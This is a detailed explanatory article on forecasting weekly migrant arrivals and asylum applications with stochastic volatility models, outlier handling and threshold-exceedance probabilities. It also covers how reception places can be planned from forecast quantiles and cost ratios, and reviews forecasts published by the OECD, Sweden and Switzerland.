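If 250 normal forecasts are correct, the chance that any outcome falls more than 4 standard deviations from its forecast mean is about 1.6%, and the kurtosis of the standardized errors should be within about 0.6 of 3. If 249 of the errors are normal and the other is 5 standard deviations, the kurtosis rises to about 4.6.

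The SD must come from a forecast made before the change occurred. Software for SV models usually also gives a smoothed estimate of the variance, which uses the whole series, including the change itself. An outlier therefore inflates the estimated variance of its own week and looks less extreme than it was. In the SV example used earlier, the forecast variance of next week's log-variance is 0.34. A change of five forecast SDs raises the most probable SD for that week by a factor of 1.8, so it then looks like a change of only 2.8 SDs. Zens and Bijak plot both versions but use the real forecast for scoring.

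SV forecasts aren't exactly normal either. Their kurtosis in the same example is 4.2, so even a good SV model would fail a strict test for normality. A better check uses the whole forecast distribution. The forecaster converts each observed change to the standard normal value with the same upper-tail probability. For example, if the forecast probability of a larger change was 0.1%, the converted value is 3.1. If the model is right, the converted values should be normal, whatever the shape of its forecasts.

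A low estimate of the degrees of freedom from a model with Student-t noise does not prove a built-in heavy tail, because one outlier in a thousand values can make normal noise look heavy-tailed. Carnero and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated series of 1,000 values that had normal noise and a variance that depended on the previous shock. The average estimate was 84 degrees of freedom, which is practically normal. When they added one outlier of 15 SD to each series, the average fell below 10.

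Outliers can also distort the estimated persistence of the variance. When Carnero and colleagues tested GARCH series of 500 or 1,000 observations with a true persistence of 0.9, two consecutive outliers of 15 SD split the estimates into two groups, one near zero and the other near one. A forecaster could therefore conclude that turbulence vanishes almost immediately or that it lasts almost indefinitely. The tests didn't cover SV models, whose variance doesn't respond mechanically to the last shock, so the errors may differ in size there.

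### Step 4: compare the models on held-out data

The competing models' forecasts differ most after a large change. Suppose a flow has just risen from 1,000 to 3,000. The constant-variance and Student-t models centre the next forecast on 3,000 and leave its width almost unchanged. An SV model also centres the forecast on 3,000 but widens it and keeps it wide for weeks. A model with additive outliers puts some probability on a return to 1,000. It therefore helps to compare the models' scores for the weeks after large changes as well as their total scores.

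SV clearly scored better than Student-t innovations on held-out sea arrivals in Italy, but not on the Channel. The switch for blocked weeks is an outlier model for zeros, but none of the models compared allows an outlier among the positive counts. A miscounted week would have given SV an unfair advantage the week after, when the count returned to normal and SV happened to have the wider forecast. A few such errors can't easily explain SV's steady gains in Italy, but they are a more plausible explanation for its intermittent gains on the Channel.

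### Step 5: repeat the analysis without the largest changes

If removing five of 250 weeks eliminates the evidence for a changing variance, that evidence depends on those five weeks. This is worth checking, but removing data biases some results much more than others.

In the two-state example the kurtosis is 6. Removing the largest 2% of changes, in either direction, lowers it to about 3.6. This eliminates four fifths of the excess kurtosis, even though the process generated every deleted change. The same trimming lowers the kurtosis of a normal distribution from 3 to about 2.5. The trimmed 3.6 is still evidence of a heavy tail, but comparing it with 3 instead of 2.5 understates that evidence. The simplest way to get the right comparison is to simulate series from the constant-variance model and trim them in the same way.

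Trimming distorts the forecasts more, because it removes the extremes whose frequency is being forecast. A normal distribution fitted to the trimmed changes has an SD of 0.87 instead of 1, and implies a change beyond 4 about once in 5,000 years. In the actual process, such a change occurs once in 239 weeks.

Deletion weakens clustering much less. When the forecaster treats the deleted weeks as missing, the correlation of successive squares in the example falls only from 0.175 to about 0.16, because turbulent weeks still contain many fairly large changes. If removing a handful of weeks eliminates the correlation, those weeks probably created it. A correlation that remains is good evidence of turbulent spells, and the forecaster should then put the deleted changes back before estimating the tail.

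The same check works for held-out scores, provided the forecaster uses the size of the change to choose which weeks to drop. Dropping the weeks in which SV did best would make even a real advantage look fragile.

### Models that allow both

Outliers and a changing variance can occur in the same series, and a model can include both. The simplest way is to give an SV model Student-t noise. Carnero and colleagues give its kurtosis as

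kurtosis = κ_ε · exp(s²)

where κ_ε is the kurtosis of the noise and s² the long-run variance of the log-variance. The correlation of successive squared changes is then

(exp(φs²) − 1) / (κ_ε · exp(s²) − 1)

where φ is the persistence of the log-variance. A heavy-tailed noise raises the kurtosis but lowers this correlation. A kurtosis of 6 with φ = 0.95 gives a correlation of 0.186 if the noise is normal. If the noise is a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom, which has a kurtosis of 4, the log-variance needs to vary less and the correlation drops to 0.094. With six degrees of freedom the noise accounts for all the kurtosis and the correlation is zero. An estimate of 0.09 from 250 weeks, with its standard error of 0.06, would be compatible with all three. Zens and Bijak leave the combination of SV and heavy tails to future work.

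Another approach treats outliers as separate events. *Core Inflation and Trend Inflation* (Stock and Watson, 2016) splits US inflation into a trend and a transitory part, each with its own stochastic volatility. Occasionally the model multiplies the transitory shock by a random factor between 2 and 10. This raises or lowers inflation for one quarter without changing the trend or the log-variance, so the next forecast is not much wider than the last.

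Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, multiply the shocks in a model of several US economic series in a similar way. The enlarged shocks carry over into later months, as one-off innovations do. They wanted to handle the spring of 2020, when monthly figures moved by amounts never seen before. An SV model whose log-variance follows a random walk treats such a month as the start of a long turbulent period and produces enormously wide forecasts. The version with outliers gave forecasts much less sensitive to those months and fitted the pandemic period best. It forecast earlier decades at least as well as ordinary SV.

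The probability that a large change is an outlier, rather than a result of higher volatility, depends on how common outliers are assumed to be. Suppose again that a change is five times the usual SD, the SV model's forecast variance for the log-variance is 0.34, and the outlier multiplier ranges from 2 to 10, as in Stock and Watson. The probability that the change is an outlier is then about two thirds if 2% of weeks are outliers, and about one third if only 0.5% are. The following weeks add evidence slowly. Each calm week at first raises the odds of an outlier by about a quarter on average. Later calm weeks raise them by less, because even a turbulent spell would be fading by then.

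Such models keep outliers in the forecast. With a 2% chance each week, the multiplier alone gives the shocks a kurtosis of about 47, even if the log-variance is constant. A forecaster who deletes past outliers, or treats them as missing, loses this part of the risk. That is right for a typing error, but not for a week in which several thousand people really arrived, however unusual the cause.

### Breaks instead of a random variance

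A few lasting changes in the variance can produce almost the same evidence as SV. Mikosch and Stărică joined two simulated GARCH series of 1,000 values each, the second with about three times the variance of the first. Within each half, the autocorrelations of the absolute values died out quickly. In the joined series they stayed positive at long lags, falsely suggesting that volatility had a very long memory. Their *Nonstationarities in Financial Time Series, the Long-Range Dependence, and the IGARCH Effects* (2004) gives the theory behind this effect.

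Breaks also inflate the estimated persistence. On weekly New York share returns from 1962 to 1987, a GARCH model had a persistence of 0.96, which implies that 12% of a shock to the variance remains after a year. Hamilton and Susmel let the average variance switch between levels and found a persistence of 0.4, which implies that less than 3% of a shock remains after a month.

Mikosch and Stărică (2004), in *Changes of Structure in Financial Time Series and the GARCH Model*, looked for breaks in daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1953 to 1990. They fitted a GARCH model to the first three years and checked whether it still fit each later window of 125 days. It fit well for about ten years. Most of the later failures pointed to a higher variance than the model allowed, and most recessions of the period coincided with such a failure. The longest failure began in 1973 and lasted almost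 four years. In the twenty years before it, the correlations of absolute returns were nearly zero at long lags, but when they added those four years to the sample, the correlations levelled off above zero.

The results are strong evidence against a single GARCH model for the whole period, but weaker evidence against a random variance, because recessions recur. A variance that rises in each recession and falls afterwards has breaks in the short run, but over many decades it looks like the two-state example with long spells. An SV model with high persistence could describe it quite well. Mikosch and Stărică say that the choice between a process with breaks and a stable one is often "just a matter of belief", and illustrate this with a simulated series of 856 zeros and ones whose runs vary enormously in length. The full series looks like one stable process, but a stretch of 300 values looks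 like a process with a break.

The Italian arrivals have slow movements of this kind. In Zens and Bijak's regressions, the log-variance is about 1.0 higher in 2017 than in 2019, after adjusting for month and wave height, so the typical shock was about 70% larger in 2017. This could reflect a turbulent spell that ended by chance or a lasting change after new policies on the route, and the regression can't separate the two.

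The choice affects the forecast. Suppose the flow in the two-state example has been turbulent for the last 50 weeks. If turbulent spells end as they usually do, the chance of a change larger than 4 SD in a given week a year from now is 0.0042, the long-run figure. If a break has permanently raised the variance, the chance is 0.021, five times as high. A model with occasional variance shifts, like the one fitted to population growth in England and Wales, puts most weight on the second forecast as long as a new shift is unlikely.

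Breaks also qualify the "structural feature" claim. Large changes are ordinary in a high-variance period, so they are still not outliers. But their past frequency helps predict how often they will occur only if such periods return.

### What a short series can settle

The next table shows the results of the clustering test on records of different lengths from the two-state example, where turbulent spells average ten weeks and calm spells average forty.

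| Length of record | Standard error | 0.175 in standard errors | Turbulent spells expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 100 weeks | 0.10 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 250 weeks | 0.06 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 500 weeks | 0.04 | 3.9 | 10 |

One year of weekly data is too little. The test will usually miss the clustering, and 23% of such years contain no turbulent weeks. Even when the test succeeds, a record with one or two turbulent spells can't show whether they recur or whether the variance changed once. Several hundred weeks are enough to reject independent shocks if spells last a couple of months. The 494 weeks of Italian data do so fairly convincingly, but the 376 weeks of Channel data don't yet.

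Breaks are harder to tell apart from SV. Mikosch and Stărică used windows of 125 observations, which cover half a year of daily prices but nearly two and a half years of weekly arrivals. The Italian series contains fewer than four such windows and the Channel series three, so a forecaster choosing between breaks and SV will have to rely mostly on what is known about the route.

The weight of the far tail is the least certain quantity. In the two-state example, a record as long as Italy's should contain about two changes beyond 4 SD, but seeing two would also be unremarkable if the true rate were half or double that. If one of the two turned out to be a late registration, the estimated rate would halve. With a record this short, an hour spent checking the few weeks with the largest changes may improve the tail estimate more than a better model would.

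## Forecasting whether a threshold will be crossed

Suppose a reception system can register 4,480 people a week, and 1,000 arrived this week. The chance that arrivals will exceed the limit next week depends on the tail of the forecast, which is hard to estimate from a short record. Under stochastic volatility (SV), it also depends on how volatile the flow is now.

### One week ahead

Suppose the log-intensity's innovations have an average standard deviation (SD) of 0.5. Arrivals would have to rise 4.48-fold to reach the limit, which is an increase of 1.5 in the natural logarithm, or three SDs. If the innovations are normal with constant variance, the chance of exceeding the limit is 0.00135, or once in 740 weeks. Poisson noise is small at these counts and hardly changes this probability.

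In the two-state example, scaled to the same average variance, the SD is 0.35 in a calm week and 0.87 in a volatile one. A rise of 1.5 is 4.2 SDs in a calm week, with a chance of about one in 90,000, and 1.7 SDs in a volatile week, with a chance of 4.2%. As before, next week is volatile with probability 0.9 after a volatile week and 0.025 after a calm one. The chance of exceeding the limit next week is therefore about 0.9 × 0.042 = 0.0375 if this week is volatile and 0.025 × 0.042 = 0.001 if it is calm. The long-run average chance is 0.008.

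Switching from a constant variance to stochastic volatility raises the forecast 28-fold in a volatile week and lowers it by about a fifth in a calm one. If the planner thinks the current week is equally likely to be calm or volatile, the forecast is the average of the calm-week and volatile-week forecasts, 0.019.

Small errors in the estimated SD also matter. If the average SD is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the chance of crossing the threshold falls by two thirds, to 0.0004, under constant variance, and by a third, to 0.024, in a volatile week. Probabilities this small are worth reporting to one significant figure at most.

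### At any time in the next 12 weeks

Opening a reception centre takes longer than a week, so planners often ask whether arrivals will exceed the limit at any time in the next few months. The table gives approximate chances for the same example.

| Arrivals exceed | Constant variance | SV, volatile this week | SV, calm this week | SV, long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,480 next week | 0.14% | 3.7% | 0.11% | 0.83% |
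| 4,480 at least once in 12 weeks | 31% | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| 20,000 at least once in 12 weeks | 6% | 15% | 4% | 6% |

The chance that the flow passes 4,480 at some point in the 12 weeks is 31%, because several ordinary increases can add up in a random walk. A flow that has already reached 3,000 can pass 4,480 with one more such increase. Treating the weeks as separate trials, each with a chance of 0.00135, would give only 1.6%, because that calculation assumes that the flow starts from 1,000 every week.

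Over 12 weeks, SV gives a lower average chance of passing 4,480 than a constant variance does. The SD of a 12-week change is 0.5 × √12 = 1.73, so the limit, though extreme for a one-week change, is less than one SD away. A changing variance makes changes of that size less likely. At 20,000, which is 1.73 SDs away, the two average chances are about equal, and SV gives a higher one only for thresholds well beyond 20,000.

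All the 12-week probabilities are probably somewhat too high for a real flow. They come from a random walk with no pull back towards an average, and random-walk forecasts of asylum applications were already too wide three months ahead.

When volatility is persistent, treating weeks as independent causes a separate error. Suppose the planner wants to know whether arrivals will rise more than 4.48-fold within a single week at some time in the next 12 weeks. The answer depends only on the variances, not on the level of the flow. If this week is volatile, the correct chance is 24%. Applying next week's 3.75% chance to all 12 weeks as if they were independent gives 37%, which is too high because the volatile spell will probably end before the 12 weeks are over. If this week is calm, the correct chance is 4.7%, but the same shortcut gives 1.3% because it ignores the growing chance that a volatile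 spell begins.

Using the long-run chance of 0.008 for every week doesn't fix this, because it gives 9.6% whatever the current state. That is too low in a volatile week and too high in a calm one. It is also slightly above the correct average over both states, 8.6%, because jumps cluster in the same few quarters and leave more quarters with none.

### How to simulate the chance

The chances for individual weeks can't be added or multiplied to give the chance over a period, because a path that is above the limit in one week is likely to be above it in the next. Under constant variance, for example, arrivals exceed 4,480 in week 12 with a chance of 19%, but many of those paths also exceed it in week 11. Forecasters therefore simulate whole paths and count how many cross. With the SV model for sea arrivals, the steps are:

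1. Take one draw from the fitted model. It contains a value for every parameter, this week's log-intensity z and this week's log-variance h.
2. Draw next week's h from its autoregression, including the random noise.
3. Draw an innovation from a normal distribution with variance exp(h), and add it to z.
4. Decide at random, with probability π, whether the route is open. If it is, draw a Poisson count with mean exp(z). Otherwise the count is zero.
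5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the path has 12 weeks, with the same parameters throughout.
6. Record whether any of the 12 counts exceeds the threshold.
7. Do the same for every draw. The share of paths that cross is the forecast.

The parameters have to stay the same within a path because an error in estimating them affects every week. For example, if the true persistence of h is higher than estimated, it is higher in all 12 weeks. Drawing new parameters each week would average these errors out and understate the forecast's uncertainty.

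Zens and Bijak keep 75,000 draws per forecast for sea arrivals and 60,000 for monthly asylum applications, where their program simulates the six future months while it fits the model. That is more than enough to estimate a 12-week chance of 20% or 30%. But for the one-week chance of 0.001, 10,000 independent paths would contain only about ten crossings, and the estimate could easily be off by a third. It is better to calculate the exact chance of crossing for each draw and average the results. If we ignore Poisson noise, this calculation only requires the normal distribution.

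Step 4 is the crudest part of the simulation. Zens and Bijak estimate π at 0.96 for Italy and 0.85 for the English Channel, so this step lowers the chance of exceeding a threshold on the Channel in any one week by 15%. The model closes the route at random, but they acknowledge that weeks without arrivals actually cluster. A planner who knows a storm has just passed should probably use the forecast for an open route.

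The planner can also use the same paths to estimate how many beds are needed. Most people stay in reception for longer than a week, so this number depends on total arrivals over several weeks, minus departures. The planner can calculate this total along each path and take a quantile of the results. Adding up the weekly 95% quantiles would give too high a figure, because few paths are that high every week.

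### How many places to prepare

How high the limit should be depends on the consequences of having too few places compared with those of having too many, which the probability of crossing a fixed limit doesn't measure. In their study of asylum applications, Zens and Bijak describe these consequences as strongly unequal. Too few places can lead to humanitarian bottlenecks and political crises, while too many usually means temporary spending on empty beds.

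Let each missing place cost c_u and each unused place cost c_o. Adding one more place to a plan for q places saves c_u if arrivals exceed q, and wastes c_o if they don't. It is worth adding as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected waste, so the best plan is the q at which the two are equal:

P(arrivals ≤ q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The planner should therefore prepare for the forecast quantile at this level. If the two costs are equal, that is the median. If an unused place costs €20 a night and a missing one costs €180, because the agency has to rent a hotel room at short notice, the level is 180/(180 + 20) = 0.9. Choosing this quantile is equivalent to minimizing the expected pinball loss.

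The next table applies it to the example, with 1,000 arrivals this week.

| Cost of a missing place relative to an unused one | Quantile | Constant variance | SV, volatile this week | SV, calm this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 1,900 | 2,880 | 1,590 |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 2,280 | 3,970 | 1,820 |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 3,200 | 7,250 | 2,420 |

If the two-state model is right and the planner prepares 1,900 places every time, there will be too few about 21% of the time after a volatile week and 4% of the time after a calm one, rather than the intended 10%. Much of the benefit of SV for this planner comes from preparing more places after volatile weeks and fewer after calm ones.

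The rule doesn't use the mean forecast, so it works even though the mean is infinite under SV. Zens and Bijak also point out that if a second agency's workload, such as the number of caseworkers it needs, always rises with arrivals, each quantile of that workload is the workload at the same quantile of arrivals. One forecast can therefore serve several agencies with different costs.

The cost ratio is hard to find. Zens and Bijak write that nobody has yet systematically asked migration officials for theirs. The ratio may also change with the size of the shortage. A hotel can take the first fifty people, but the next five thousand may end up on the street, and in that case the planner should prepare for more than the simple formula suggests. If places take eight weeks to open, the planner needs the forecast for eight weeks ahead, and a calm week now is much less reassuring about conditions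 that far ahead.

Zens and Bijak recommend using calm periods to set up contingency funds and to position staff and supplies before turbulence begins. They also suggest modular reception centres that can open and close quickly, which limit the harm when a forecast is too high or too low.

### What "one week in 100" means

Zens and Bijak explain the 99% quantile as a level that arrivals exceed about once every 100 weeks, or roughly every two years. They call this reading heuristic because it assumes that weeks are independent. How reasonable that assumption is depends on whether the threshold moves.

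If the forecaster calculates a new 99% quantile every week from a correct model, each week has a 1% chance of an exceedance, whatever happened before. The quantile rises in volatile periods just enough to keep that chance constant. Exceedances then don't bunch, but they still come at irregular intervals. The chance of none in 100 weeks is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

A fixed threshold for weekly increases behaves differently. In the two-state example, 1% of weeks have a rise of more than 2.85 average SDs, about a fourfold increase. Nearly all of these rises occur in volatile weeks, and each volatile week has a 5% chance of one.

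| | Independent weeks | Two-state example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weeks with such a rise | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of none in the next 100 weeks | 37% | 45% |
| Chance of another in the 12 weeks after one | 11% | 28% |

The average wait is 100 weeks in both columns, but with clustering that average combines many short waits with a few very long ones. A planner who has just had a "one week in 100" event should therefore expect the next one sooner than without clustering.

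A random-walk model gives no return period for a fixed number of arrivals, such as 4,480 a week. The flow has no long-run average, so the share of weeks above 4,480 never settles to a fixed value. Once the flow has passed the limit, it has roughly an even chance or better of being above it the following week. This matters for schemes like those Zens and Bijak suggest, in which other countries automatically take in some of the arrivals once the number passes a high percentile. A fixed trigger could stay on for months, while one based on a moving forecast quantile would switch off as soon as the forecast caught up with the surge, even if reception centres were still full.

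Clustered exceedances can also reveal a bad forecast. If a forecaster in the two-state example assumes constant variance and publishes a 99% quantile each week, arrivals exceed it in 9% of volatile weeks and 0.05% of calm ones. Three exceedances within two months, after several years without any, would strongly suggest that the variance changes.

A planner responsible for many countries will see exceedances far more often. If each of the 27 EU countries has its own 95% quantile, an average of 1.35 countries should exceed their quantiles each month. A shared shock can push ten countries over in the same month, so planning a common emergency fund requires simulating all the countries jointly.

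### What agencies publish

In a 2026 review, *Current state of play*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that at least 13 member countries regularly forecast asylum applications, but only Sweden and the United States forecast irregular border crossings. Most EU countries assess irregular migration with a risk model from Frontex, the EU's border agency, but the model doesn't directly estimate future flows. The short-range threshold forecasts described above would therefore be new to most governments, at least for sea arrivals.

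The OECD's *Migration Anticipation and Preparedness* reports that most systems combine statistical models with expert judgement. In Finland, for example, a network of public authorities and other organizations updates the forecasts three times a year, according to the Finnish Immigration Service (2026).

The OECD's *How should forecasts be presented to policymakers* offers advice close to what a planner needs. It recommends ranges, quantiles and the chance of exceeding a given level, and explains that annual arrivals should exceed their 95% quantile once in 20 years if the forecasts are well calibrated. But almost no agency has a long enough record of annual forecasts to check their calibration.

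The OECD's *How can the model be evaluated?* suggests that it may be better to check the 50% and 80% intervals than the 99% interval, because migration data are scarce and extremes are hard to estimate. This is statistically sensible, but the top of an 80% interval is only the 90% quantile. That quantile suits a planner with a cost ratio of 9 to 1, while a planner with a ratio of 99 to 1 needs the 99% quantile, which these checks don't cover.

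The same guide suggests the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and treats an average below 0.25 as better than guessing. This standard is far too easy to meet for rare events. In the one-week example, a forecaster who always gave a probability of zero would score 0.008. The correct SV forecast would average 0.0081 and the constant-variance forecast 0.0083, so telling them apart by this score would take a very long record.

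Sweden publishes unusually detailed figures. Migrationsverket's *Verksamhets- och utgiftsprognos, juli 2026* (2026), from the Swedish Migration Agency, gives a planning figure and a range for asylum applications:

| Year | Planning figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4,200 | 3,000–7,500 |
| 2027 | 3,700 | 2,700–10,000 |
| 2028 | 4,700 | 2,700–20,000 |

The ranges widen quickly and extend much further up than down, as they should for a flow that can surge. But the agency's tables don't give the ranges' probabilities, which a planner needs to work out the risk beyond the range. Suppose the forecast for 2027 is lognormal with a median of 3,700. The chance of more than 15,000 applications is then about 3.6% if 10,000 is the 90% quantile, but only about 0.05% if it is the 99% quantile.

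The EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, reported in September 2025 that the Swiss migration office still expected 12,000 applications that year from people fleeing Ukraine, plus or minus 3,000. Swissinfo's *Asylum applications continue to fall in Switzerland* reports that the total was 12,897, well inside that range. This is a weak test because eight months had already passed and the range had no stated probability.

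The Swiss forecast for ordinary asylum applications has been less accurate. In January 2026 the office's most likely scenario for the year was 25,000 applications, according to Swissinfo's *Asylum applications in Switzerland expected to drop in 2026* (2026). The office later cut its forecast to about 22,000, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss asylum applications set to fall below forecast* (2026), which gives the original figure as 26,000. Overestimating applications costs money but does not leave anyone without a bed.

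Swedish point forecasts for 2025 were accurate by the start of the year. Migrationsverket's *Verksamhets- och utgiftsprognos, februari 2025* (2025) lowered the forecast from about 9,500 applicants, which proved 41% too high, to about 7,000. According to Länsstyrelserna, Sweden's county administrative boards, 6,734 people applied. None of these outcomes came from a surge year, so they show little about how the agencies would handle the upper tail.

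Staffing seems to follow recent arrivals more than the upper quantiles of forecasts. Swissinfo's *Swiss migration office cuts jobs due to fewer asylum arrivals* reported that the Swiss migration office cut 83 asylum-processing jobs after arrivals fell. The posts were temporary, so cutting them may have been reasonable if the office can refill them quickly. A Swiss asylum conference had called for housing and staffing that cope better with sudden rises in arrivals, according to a statement published by the SODK (2025), which represents the cantons' social affairs ministers.

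### Forecasts that ignore causes

Every model in the threshold example uses only past arrivals, with no data on wars, laws or smuggling networks, so none can predict a turning point. In *Black Swans and Grey Rhinos*, Bijak and Czaika (2020) blame missed surges largely on limited knowledge of the early signs that the causes of migration are changing. They call for better theory, data and models.

SV doesn't directly resolve this objection. It doesn't forecast the direction of changes, and its estimated volatility rises only after large changes have begun. In the example, the forecast chance is 0.001 when the first jump out of a calm spell occurs, so the planner gets practically no warning.

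Models that include causes also have a poor record. Before and after the EU's eastward enlargement in 2004, economists forecast migration from the new member states using incomes, unemployment and similar variables, and the OECD says their forecasts were far below the actual flows. These models also require forecasts of the causes themselves, such as a war that drives arrivals, and the uncertainty of those forecasts adds to the uncertainty about how the causes affect migration. But leaving out causes does not guarantee a good forecast, because the OECD also finds that traditional time-series extrapolations are biased or badly calibrated in most cases.

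Outside knowledge helps forecasters most when it concerns known changes in the law. Migrationsverket cut its 2025 forecast sharply, mainly because of a government bill that would limit repeat asylum applications, and the new figure was close to the outcome. Extrapolating from past applications could not have taken the bill into account. But using such knowledge also makes forecasts depend heavily on single assumptions. In July 2026 Migrationsverket raised its 2027 forecast of Ukrainian applications for temporary protection from about 1,000 to about 10,000, because the European Commission had proposed extending the scheme by a year.

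A planner can combine officials' estimates of an event's probability and likely effect with a model's estimate of the spread around each outcome. Suppose this week is calm, with 1,000 arrivals, and officials see a 10% chance that a border agreement will collapse next week and double the expected flow. The chance of more than 4,480 arrivals next week is about 1.5% if the agreement collapses and 0.1% if it doesn't. The combined forecast is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 0.24%, more than twice the figure from the model alone.
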